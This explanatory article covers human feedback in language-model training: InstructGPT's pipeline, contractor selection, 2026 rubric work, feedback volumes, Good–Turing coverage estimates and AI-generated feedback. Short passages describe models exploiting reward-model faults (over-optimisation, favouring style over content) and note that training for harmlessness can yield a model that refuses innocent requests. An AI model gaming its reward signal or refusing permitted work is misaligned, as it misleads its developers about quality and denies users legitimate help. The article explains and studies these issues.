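# Human feedback contractors in language-model training: how much they cover and what follows

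## What do human feedback contractors do?

Human feedback contractors are people whom AI companies pay, usually through an outside firm, to write, compare or grade a language model's outputs. They are also called annotators, labelers or AI trainers. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Even so, contractors' judgements are few compared with the amount of text that goes into a model and the number of situations that arise once the public can use it.

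### Before the contractors: pretraining

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words if the words are common and parts of words otherwise. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run an enormous body of text through the model, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the tokens that actually came next would have had a slightly higher probability. Pretraining can use so much text because each prediction is checked against the next token in the text, so nobody has to mark any of it as good or bad.

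Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Suppose a user asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. The base model may write the story, or it may write a second writing exercise, since on many web pages one exercise follows another. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, could partly work around this by putting a few worked examples before their request, so that a good answer became the natural continuation.

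### One prompt through InstructGPT

InstructGPT is the model that OpenAI made out of GPT-3 with the help of contractors. It is old by now, and laboratories have added a good deal to the recipe since, but they still use its parts. The bear story is one of the illustrative prompts that Ouyang and colleagues print, and it will do to show the order of the steps. (In reality OpenAI built a separate dataset for each step, so a given prompt need not have gone through all of them.)

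A contractor first reads the request and writes a demonstration, which is the story that the model should have written. The model is then trained further to imitate such answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Much as in pretraining, the algorithm raises the probability of each of the contractor's tokens, given the prompt. OpenAI's team made 16 passes through the demonstrations. The usual check, the model's predictions on demonstrations held back from training, showed overfitting after one pass, but the team continued because contractors preferred the outputs of models trained for longer.

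Next, the fine-tuned model writes four to nine bear stories, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. Each ranking is split into comparisons, which are judgements that one of two outputs to the same prompt is better. Four stories give six pairs and nine give 36, so a single job yields a lot of training signal, though less than 36 independent judgements would, because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model trained on them overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch solved the problem.

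The usual reason for having contractors rank stories instead of writing more of them, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Someone who can't write a decent story about a bear and a seal can still tell which of two is duller.

The rankings are then used to train a reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. OpenAI built it from a fine-tuned model by removing the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, and training it to output the score instead.

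Contractors take no part in the last step, reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although in this step the feedback on each new answer comes from the reward model, which predicts what the contractors would have preferred.

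Such a predictor has faults, and training against it will find them. If the reward model happens to overrate long stories, the stories will get longer. Researchers speak of over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while real quality falls. To hold this back, OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the model drifted away from its fine-tuned starting point:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

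Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the probability the model in training gives the answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability the fine-tuned model gave it before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. If an answer's probability has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand, the ratio is 1,000, its natural logarithm is about 6.9, and the answer loses 6.9 times β from its score. The reward model's score must be high enough to make up for this loss.

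The ranking and reinforcement steps can repeat. Contractors compare outputs of the improved model, and the developers train a new reward model on those comparisons and use it to train the language model further. Lambert stresses that the comparisons should be on-policy data, meaning feedback on outputs of the model being trained or at least of its close relatives. Models write differently, and a reward model is most reliable on the kind of text it was trained on. This is one reason companies have to keep buying new comparisons.

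### How comparisons become scores

Contractors never give the bear story a score of 2.3. They only put it above or below another story, and something has to turn these verdicts into numbers. The formula for doing so is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It makes the probability that a person prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their scores:

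P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two stories have equal scores, the probability is 50%. If story A scores 1 more than story B, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. For each pair, the algorithm uses the current scores to compute the probability of the contractor's actual choice. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss, which training tries to minimize. If the reward model scores A 1 point above B and the contractor also chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, and the scores hardly need to move. If the contractor chose B instead, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and the correction to the gap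 is nearly three times as strong. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they best predict the contractors' choices.

The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt would not change them. OpenAI set the zero point by convention at the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations. A high score therefore means that an answer is better than the alternatives people saw, and Lambert points out that a model can learn from a comparison even if all the answers in it are wrong. Contractors often record how strongly they prefer an answer on a scale of five or eight steps, but some developers, including Anthropic in its early work, reduced these ratings to a win or loss for training. A predicted 73% chance that one answer will be preferred can describe one person who wavers or a group in which about a quarter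 disagree with the rest. The reward model gives each answer only a single score, so its output can be the same in both cases.

### Who the InstructGPT contractors were, and what OpenAI told them

About 40 people produced the rankings used to train InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, after a screening test. Customers' prompts could touch on sensitive matters, so the test was designed largely to find people who would notice them. Candidates flagged prompts and answers that might be toxic, sexual, violent or political, and ranked model outputs. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7. They were also asked for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise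 offensive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the flags and the rankings, and a 6 out of 7 on the writing, but these were soft limits and the final choice was subjective.

OpenAI therefore selected contractors partly for their agreement with its own staff. According to the paper, this means the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers. The paper does not claim that the procedure captures human values at large. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

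Contractors stood in for customers whose prompts they had not written, so they could only guess from the text what each customer wanted. Their instructions were to infer the intention as best they could and to skip any task that was very unclear.

OpenAI rewrote its instructions several times during the project. Under the instructions for the final evaluations, outputs should be helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly, and does not assume that "football" means American football. A truthful answer rejects false premises, so "it's not totally clear" is a failure if the user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. When the criteria conflict, contractors should usually prefer the more truthful and harmless output, but they may choose the other if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless,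 and outside high-stakes fields such as medical advice or loan applications. In borderline cases, they should ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

During training the priorities had been reversed, and the contractors who produced the training data were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. If a user asked for something dangerous, an answer that complied would tend to rank above a refusal under the training priority, but below it under the evaluation priority. The reward model therefore learned from a different standard than the one the evaluators used. The researchers knew this, and said that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. But they said that training for these would have meant deciding when a model should refuse, which depends on the application and can produce a model that refuses innocent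 requests. They left that to later work.

The mismatch was one of emphasis, since contractors also considered truthfulness and possible harm during training. The result was a clear success by the contractors' own judgment, as they preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time. But even when forty people rank a great many outputs, what the model learns from them still depends on a paragraph in their instructions about what to put first. InstructGPT is an early and well-documented case of this dependence, which a count of comparisons doesn't show.

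### The work in 2026

Contractors still rank and grade conversations. In *I Work in Hollywood. Everyone Who Used to Make TV Is Now Secretly Training AI*, the screenwriter Fowler (2026) reports 20 contracts on five platforms in eight months. Her first task was to read a real user's conversation with a chatbot, grade the response from 1 to 5 against a "bible" that set out how the assistant should respond, and write a justification. Many of the users were asking about their own feelings and relationships. Other contractors work on images and sound. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* describes a video editor who captions everything that happens in a clip and rates the quality of model-generated videos.

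Much of the newer work is slower and requires professional knowledge. The journalist Josh Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers for a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, which *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) presents in Chinese. He explains the change roughly as follows. Chatbots trained on people's ratings became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, and a model can improve by trial and error against that check. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies set out to create such tests by paying professionals to write down what good work in their field consists of.

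A rubric is the written list of criteria for one task. On one project that Dzieza describes, several hundred people invented questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote the ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made it ideal. One such task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. An InstructGPT contractor, by comparison, ranked a handful of outputs at a time. A single item now takes far more thought, and the same number of working hours produces far fewer items.

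Some contractors write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and others use them to grade chatbots' answers. Some write out the steps behind an ideal answer in the style of a chatbot's reasoning. Laboratories sometimes want only problems that current models fail, known in the trade as "stumpers". These are hard to find, since a model may solve advanced physics problems but tell a traveller to change trains between two lines that don't meet.

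Mercor calls the most elaborate version of this work world-building. A team of lawyers, consultants or bankers gets its own e-mail accounts, calendars and chat, and plays out a project at an invented firm. One such firm was a mining company considering a move into data centres. The team produces a hundred or more documents, and a second team uses them to devise tasks that a model in this simulated office will fail. Contractors then write new rubrics and ideal answers. One worker recalled spending 16-hour days making the files.

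This fits Lambert's description from the buyers' side. He writes that, besides comparisons, buyers now use people mainly to write prompts, which determine the topics a model trains on, and to do difficult tasks at the limit of what models can do.

The contractors often do not know whose model they are training. Managers refer only to "the client", projects have code names, and contracts forbid workers who find out to tell anyone, even colleagues. Some can only guess what their work is for. One man, who marks to the millisecond when speakers in audio clips start and stop, supposes that he is helping a chatbot hold smoother conversations, but nobody has told him so. At OpenAI in 2022, researchers answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. But a communications specialist who graded for a leading laboratory told the Turkish news site Bianet that team leaders rarely answered questions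 about shifting guidelines, while the client sharply cut the time for each task. These accounts come from a few dozen people, many of them using pseudonyms and some with a grievance. They are good evidence of what kinds of task exist, but not of how common each kind is.

Dzieza describes a retail expert whose job was to write prompts that stump models. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, asked chatbots how to make her prompts harder, and had another chatbot make the wording sound more human. Data companies forbid this and try to catch it, but when they miss it, they record a model's work as a person's, which complicates any attempt to count human feedback.

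### Three meanings of coverage

"How much do the contractors cover?" can refer to the quantity of feedback, who gave it, or the range of situations in which a model has to behave well. The answer differs widely depending on which is meant, and people who argue about human feedback often mean different things.

Volume share is human feedback as a fraction of all training data, measured in tokens or examples. If a company pretrains a model on ten trillion tokens and pays contractors for ten million tokens of demonstrations, the demonstrations have a volume share of about one in a million.

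Direct share is the fraction of feedback signals that came from a person, as opposed to a reward model, an AI grader or an automatic check. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts, and contractors labelled none of them. The direct share in that step was therefore zero, although every score came from a reward model trained on people's rankings. For current models the figure is mostly guesswork, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest ones is unknown.

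Situational coverage is the fraction of situations arising in use that resemble one on which people gave feedback. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, and the rest was spread over at least 20 other languages. Contractors had therefore given very little feedback on requests like one for the bear story in Swahili, and another 10,000 English stories would have raised the volume share without improving coverage of that request. Situational coverage is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on what counts as resemblance. The Swahili request is the same task as the English one in a different language, and whether that makes it covered depends partly on how the model generalises. InstructGPT did sometimes follow instructions in languages that were very rare in its feedback data.

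## How large is human feedback beside the pretraining data?

Volume share is the easiest kind of coverage to calculate if the developer has published its counts. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote about two tokens of answers for every million tokens of pretraining text. This ratio is a poor guide to how much the feedback can change a model.

### InstructGPT's demonstrations in tokens

The InstructGPT training set held 12,725 demonstrations. Of these, 11,295 answered prompts that contractors had written themselves, and 1,430 answered prompts from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues give an average length of 38 tokens for the first group and 88 for the second. (Their averages include some validation data, which hardly matters here.) The total is

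11,295 × 38 + 1,430 × 88 ≈ 555,000 tokens

Most of the answers were very short. Half of the answers to prompts that contractors wrote themselves were 18 tokens or fewer, about one sentence.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, according to its paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The demonstrations amount to 1.85 tokens for every million of those. English Wikipedia was one of the smaller parts of GPT-3's corpus, at 3 billion tokens, but it was still more than 5,000 times as large as the demonstrations, and the model was trained on it 3.4 times over.

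Including the prompts that contractors wrote brings the total to about 5.5 million tokens, or 18 per million pretraining tokens. These prompts averaged 437 tokens because many contained worked examples. However, this total is inflated because it counts some of the contractors' text repeatedly. Early in the project, contractors would write one instruction with a set of examples, and OpenAI then made several training items from it by drawing different examples each time.

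### The rankings in bits

Tokens are a poor unit for measuring the rankings, because a contractor who ranks nine stories writes nothing. The contractor contributes an order, and the information in it can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, each with a ranking of four to nine outputs. Four outputs have 4! = 24 possible orders, so a ranking of four carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Nine outputs have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of nine carries at most about 18.5 bits. The maximum for the whole set is therefore between 152,000 bits (if every ranking had four outputs) and 613,000 bits (if every ranking had nine). The higher figure is about 77 kilobytes, much less than a typical phone photograph.

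Contractors could also declare ties. Counting every possible pattern of ties would raise the upper figure to about 94 kilobytes, but OpenAI dropped tied pairs from the reward model's training. Contractors also scored outputs for quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether they contained violence, but the reward model's loss depends only on which output ranked higher.

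The rankings contain less information than the ceiling because some orders are far more likely than others and because contractors make mistakes and disagree. For example, a fluent answer nearly always ranks above gibberish.

The number of comparisons can overstate how much information the rankings contain. The 33,207 rankings split into between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. A ranking of nine outputs holds at most 18.5 bits, although it gives 36 pairs, which could hold 36 bits if they were independent. They aren't independent because if story A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so comparing A with C adds no information.

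The demonstrations probably carried more information than the rankings, though there were far fewer of them. At two bits per token, their 555,000 tokens would hold about 140 kilobytes. GPT-3's largest source of pretraining data, web pages from Common Crawl, took up 570 gigabytes after filtering, more than seven million times the upper limit for the rankings. Text is repetitive, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, but even compressed tenfold, the pages would be about 700,000 times that limit.

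### What later developers disclosed

Meta has published counts for some of its Llama models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 27,540 demonstrations, 1,418,091 comparisons and 2 trillion pretraining tokens.

Meta could have used far more demonstrations. The team started with public collections of instructions and answers but found many of them too uniform or too poor. It got notably better results after replacing millions of those examples with a smaller number from its own vendors. It then checked 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the contractors', so it put more of its annotation effort into comparisons.

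For each comparison, a contractor wrote a prompt, chose between two answers from different variants of the model, and rated the strength of the preference on a four-step scale. Two answers and four strengths give eight possible outcomes, so each judgment holds at most three bits of information. The judgments in all 1.4 million comparisons therefore hold at most about 530 kilobytes.

The same comparisons amount to much more data if one counts the text that contractors had to read. An average example, including the earlier conversation, was about 800 tokens long, so the total was about 1.1 billion tokens, or one for every 1,800 tokens of pretraining data. But models wrote most of that text. The comparisons' share of the data changes by orders of magnitude depending on whether one counts the verdicts or the text being judged, so any quoted share needs to specify which.

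Meta's April 2024 model card for Llama 3 lists more than 10 million "human-annotated examples" and over 15 trillion pretraining tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the 3.1 versions released that July, breaks the human preference comparisons down by type (82% general English, 7% coding) and gives the average length of an example, but not the total number of comparisons. Interconnects' *Llama 3*, a commentary on the April release, also noted that Meta had not disclosed most details of the training data.

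| Model | Pretraining tokens | Demonstrations | Rankings or comparisons | Human items per billion pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 300 billion | 12,725 | 33,207 rankings of 4–9 outputs | 153 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 2 trillion | 27,540 | 1,418,091 comparisons | 723 |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | over 15 trillion | no separate count | no separate count; over 10 million examples of all kinds | about 670 |
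| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 15.6 trillion | percentages only | percentages only | unknown |

The last column is the number of human items divided by the number of pretraining tokens. Both numbers grew about sevenfold between Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the ratio barely changed. Human feedback at Meta seems to have kept pace with pretraining in those years.

I wouldn't lean on this too hard, though, because an "item" means something different in each row.

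An InstructGPT ranking counts once, no matter how many outputs it covers. For Llama 3.1, Meta split each conversation into one example per turn, and conversations averaged 3.8 turns. If Meta counted the April examples the same way, 10 million of them could come from fewer than 3 million conversations. Meta also discarded Llama 3.1 comparisons in which the contractor found the two answers similar, so it collected more judgements than it trained on.

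Companies that sell access to a model without releasing its parameters tend to publish less. Touvron and colleagues complained in 2023 that the fine-tuning behind products such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude was often neither transparent nor easy to reproduce. Outsiders usually know neither the amount of feedback nor the amount of pretraining text. Mercor's payroll shows that laboratories buy a great deal of human work, but spending can't be converted into a token count because one task may take a minute and another a day.

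### Why volume share misleads

Fine-tuning influences a model more than its share of the training data, two tokens in a million, would suggest. Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Fine-tuning has this much influence because of when it happens, how often it repeats its data and how it uses compute.

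Fine-tuning comes last, so no later stage overwrites it, and even a short final stage can undo part of what a model learned in pretraining. In OpenAI's first experiments with reinforcement learning, a model pretrained on 300 billion tokens got worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI repaired most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the last stage. Meta saw a similar loss in Llama 2, which got worse at writing rhymes after a round of fine-tuning that used only samples from the round before.

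Fine-tuning also repeats its data. OpenAI made 16 passes through the demonstrations for the version of the model it trained on demonstrations alone, which raises their share of the training volume from about 2 in a million to about 30. It made only two passes for the version that went on to reinforcement learning, which gives a share of about 4 in a million, so repetition alone explains little of fine-tuning's effect.

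The number of updates matters more. An update is one adjustment of the parameters after one batch of data. GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million tokens, so pretraining took about 94,000 updates. OpenAI fine-tuned the same model on demonstrations, which were short answers, in batches of eight. One pass took about 1,600 updates and 16 passes took about 25,000, more than a quarter as many as pretraining. These updates were smaller, because the peak learning rate, which scales them, was about a twelfth of the rate in pretraining.

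For the version that went on to reinforcement learning, two passes through the demonstrations took about 3,200 updates, and reinforcement learning took another 4,000. Together, these are nearly 8% of the number of updates in pretraining.

Fine-tuning's share is larger by compute, which Ouyang and colleagues measure in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 of these. Fine-tuning on demonstrations alone took 4.9, about 0.13% as much, and training the final InstructGPT model took 60, or 1.6%. That 1.6% is nearly 9,000 times the demonstrations' share of tokens.

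Some of the 1.6% went to further training on pretraining data. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote 256,000 answers for the reward model to score, and OpenAI mixed in eight times as many pretraining examples, about 2 million. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. By the same rule, if each of the 2 million examples filled the model's context of 2,048 tokens, they would have used about 51 of the 60 petaflop/s-days, leaving about 9 for everything else, or 0.25% of the compute used for pretraining.

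Most of the compute in the reinforcement learning stage may have gone to web pages and books. The 0.25% figure is a rough estimate and would be higher if the examples were shorter, but it is still more than a thousand times the demonstrations' share by volume.

These ratios show that a share of two in a million isn't necessarily too small to matter, but they don't measure influence directly. An update's effect depends on what the model can already do and on whether successive updates change the model in the same direction.

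### A million comparisons and a week of ChatGPT

Human feedback can also be compared with the number of situations a model meets in use. Panto, a company that compiles ChatGPT statistics, puts ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 at 18 billion messages a week. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* gives more than 2.5 billion a day, about the same rate, and calls this OpenAI's latest official figure.

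ChatGPT receives 18 billion messages a week, or a million about every 34 seconds. At that rate, it receives as many messages as there are comparisons in Llama 2's set every 48 seconds. Matching Llama 3's 10 million examples takes less than six minutes, and matching InstructGPT's 33,207 ranked prompts takes just over one second.

Traffic is probably higher now. Panto counts 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 900 million a year later, and Superlines reports that OpenAI announced more than a billion in August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) had described the service as about to reach that number. People also write more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

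No company could have people label even a thousandth of this traffic at the rate Meta labelled data for Llama 2. That would be 18 million messages a week, more than twelve times Meta's entire set. Labelling most of the traffic would be a waste of time anyway, because many requests are alike. Thousands of people ask for a polite e-mail to a landlord, and feedback on a few of those requests may be enough to cover the rest. The important quantity is the share of traffic that belongs to kinds of request the contractors never saw.

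### Estimating the share of unseen situations

The Good–Turing estimate uses the labelled prompts to estimate what share of future prompts will be of a kind not yet seen. Once the labelled prompts are sorted into kinds, the estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once divided by the total number of labelled prompts. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the basic idea.

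If 200 of 1,000 labelled prompts are each the only one of their kind, about 20% of future prompts will belong to kinds missing from the set.

We can use the prompts people saw to estimate how common the unseen kinds are. Suppose we take out one of the 1,000 prompts and check whether any of the other 999 is of the same kind. If we repeat this for every prompt, we find no match for the 200 that are the only one of their kind, which is 20% of the set. A future prompt from the same source is in the same position as the one we took out, so the chance that its kind is new should also be about 20%.

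In symbols, let pᵢ be the share of all prompts that belong to kind i, n the number of labelled prompts, and N₁ the number of kinds that appear once. A given kind appears exactly once with probability n · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate:

E[N₁] / n = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The next prompt belongs to kind i with probability pᵢ, and that kind is missing from the labelled set with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The true unseen share is therefore, on average,

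Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − pᵢ) in each term, which is close to 1 when kind i is rare. We don't need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

The estimate assumes that labelled and future prompts are independent draws from the same source. InstructGPT's data violate this assumption. Contractors wrote most of the demonstration prompts and were told to make them diverse, so a Good–Turing estimate on those would predict how often the next contractor will think of something new, but would be a poor guide to what customers will ask. The ranked prompts came mostly from customers, but only from those who used OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out the models. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which skewed the group toward people in the company's networks.

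Prompts from one customer also resemble each other. If a customer sends the same unusual request twice, it no longer counts as one of a kind, and the estimate comes out too low for everyone else. OpenAI allowed for this when it tested its models by keeping customers in the test set out of the training set. A coverage estimate could allow for it by counting the kinds of request that only one customer sent. OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, which raises the estimate because it turns some repeated requests into single ones.

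The prompts users send also change over time. In OpenAI's adoption figures, users had tried twice as many distinct tasks after six months as when they signed up. A sample of prompts that was representative last winter can therefore miss much of what people ask now.

The estimate depends even more on what counts as a "kind" of prompt. OpenAI sorted InstructGPT's prompts into ten uses, such as brainstorming and summarization, and the rarest still had 971 prompts. No kind appears only once, so the estimated unseen share is zero. If each different wording counts as its own kind, nearly every prompt appears only once, and the same data give an estimate close to 100%.

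A useful definition lies somewhere between them. Two prompts should count as the same kind if feedback on one teaches the model how to handle the other. As with the Swahili bear story, nobody can tell that from the prompts alone. The reliability of an estimate like 20% therefore depends on how the prompts were sorted, and two careful people could sort the same thousand prompts and get quite different answers.

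Feedback can also include a broad category but have few examples of it. According to OpenAI's tags, 1.1% of the ranked training prompts and 0.3% of the demonstration prompts asked for a moral judgement. The team did not tag every prompt for every feature, but if those percentages hold throughout, there were only about 365 rankings and 40 demonstrations for the full range of moral questions that customers might ask.

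The small size of the labelled set matters most for rare requests. If a kind of request makes up one message in a million, the chance that it is missing from 33,207 randomly chosen prompts is (1 − 0.000001)³³²⁰⁷, or about 97%. With a million labelled prompts, the chance is still 37%. ChatGPT users would send a request that rare about 18,000 times a week.

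## How much of the feedback comes directly from people?

In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, every score came from the reward model rather than a person. Developers now have four more substitutes for contractors' work: judgements by other models, demonstrations written by models, automatic checks, and rubrics that experts write and models apply. All four depend on decisions that people made earlier, and AI companies pay far more for those decisions than they did a year ago.

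### The reward model as a multiplier

The reward model scored about 256,000 answers, about eight for each prompt. None of the feedback in this step came directly from people, but the share was much higher over the whole procedure. The contractors made 33,207 rankings of four to nine outputs each, covering between 133,000 and 299,000 outputs. People therefore judged between 34% and 54% of all outputs judged by either a person or the reward model.

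That figure covers only one model. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 256,000 answers for each, and used a single reward model for all three. Counting all three runs lowers the human share to between 15% and 28%, although the contractors did no extra work. With ten million answers, it would be between 1% and 3%. Each additional score requires only computing time, so the share that comes directly from people falls whenever a developer trains for longer on the same rankings.

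OpenAI also used the reward model's scores to make some decisions that it could have asked people to make. The team used them to choose which version of the fine-tuned model to keep. Two of the researchers held a contest to find the best opening text for making the original GPT-3 follow instructions, and they used the scores to determine the winner.

To test how well the reward model predicted the choices of contractors it hadn't learned from, the team split the contractors into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. It correctly predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose rankings it had trained on, so it hadn't merely memorised the tastes of particular contractors. Part of the remaining error comes from contractors' own inconsistency, which no reward model could predict.

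If one contractor misreads a story, the mistake affects one ranking among thousands and mostly averages out, but the reward model applies a bias that many contractors share to every answer it scores. Reward models also learn shortcuts of their own. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the team's previous reward model on pairs of answers in which one had better content. When the two answers matched in style, the model chose the better one 71.9% of the time. When the worse answer had the better style, the model was right only 42.1% of the time, which is worse than chance.

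### AI feedback

In AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons that a reward model learns from. Anthropic popularized the idea in 2022 with Constitutional AI, a method for training a model to be harmless without having contractors label harmful answers.

The method has two stages. In the first, the developers prompt the model to criticise its own answers against a written principle and rewrite them, then fine-tune it on the rewritten answers. For example, the model might rewrite an answer that explained how to get into a neighbour's wireless network. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a model chooses the one that better fits a principle. The developers train a reward model on these choices, as they would on contractors' rankings, and then use it for reinforcement learning. Anthropic kept using human comparisons for helpfulness.

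People still choose the principles, the prompts and the model that acts as judge. A principle of a few sentences can therefore influence a very large number of comparisons, even if it is badly worded. The judge also adds errors. It may favor whichever answer comes first, so Liu and colleagues shuffle the order. If the judge comes from the same family as the model in training, both may have learned the same falsehood, and the judge will then accept it.

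How much this matters depends on the judge. Liu and colleagues list results on JudgeBench, a test in which a judge picks the correct one of two answers to a hard question. GPT-4o scored 59.8%, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 86.2% at its highest setting. On coding questions, GPT-4o scored 59.5% and o3-mini scored 100%. The gap was much smaller on knowledge questions, 50.6% against 67.5%, presumably because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. Stronger models have since replaced both, so these scores are a poor guide to today's judges.

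### How Skywork labelled 26 million comparisons

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public datasets, each a pair of answers with the better one labelled. In over 99% of the comparisons, a model had written the prompt, the answers or both. The labels varied widely in quality, so the team had to work out which ones to trust.

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs in eight rounds. For each pair, a model wrote notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities the user would want, and how to judge the pair. Human annotators corrected the notes on the pairs they labelled and made the final choice. They had to look up facts with a search engine and have a model run any code. They could consult a chatbot but were not allowed to let it make the decision.

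The team then trained a reward model on model-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-labelled pairs, and used the results to choose which pairs to label next. Let p be the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice in a pair. If p was 0.5 or less, the team fetched the eight pairs most similar to that one from the unchecked pool. If p was higher, the team fetched 8 × (1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up, which gives four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.95. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples. A single human label could therefore both reveal a weakness in the reward model and later serve as an example for labelling similar pairs.

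No people took part in the second stage, which covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The team kept a pair if its existing label matched the output of the best reward model from the first stage. Otherwise, language models judged the pair, again using human-labelled examples. The team also trained a second reward model only on human-verified labels and used it as a further filter. About 5 million pairs passed this consistency check without any new labelling.

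The resulting training set had 26 million pairs. Even if people had labelled every pair in the 80,000-pair starting set and the first stage, their direct share would be about 4%. The real share is lower because models labelled part of the first stage.

Still, the human part seems to have mattered a great deal. In an experiment on the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points.

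Another experiment varied the help that annotators got. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, which is too little to mean much because the subsets differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had the model's notes, and 3.2 when they had search engines and chatbots as well. The useful "human" labels were largely the joint work of people and machines. Liu and colleagues count a label as human whenever a person made the final judgement, so by this definition the share of feedback that comes directly from people includes a lot of machine help.

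If the reward model overlooks some kind of mistake, the second stage will keep pairs whose labels reward that mistake, and the next reward model will learn from them. When the team took pairs from the 14 million it had discarded, reversed their labels and added them to the training set, its best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original public labels were probably the wrong way round, though nobody checked the reversed pairs by hand.

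Liu and colleagues say that full automation did not give them satisfactory results and that they couldn't afford to run the newest reasoning models as judges at this scale. The 0.1 points therefore reflect the judges they had in 2025, and a better judge might well narrow the gap.

### Synthetic demonstrations

A model can also write the answers that another model imitates. NVIDIA fine-tuned Nemotron-4 340B, released in 2024, mostly on data of this kind. Models proposed topics, turned them into prompts, and wrote the answers. For longer conversations, a model also wrote the user's messages. NVIDIA then scored the results with a reward model trained on people's ratings and discarded those that scored poorly.

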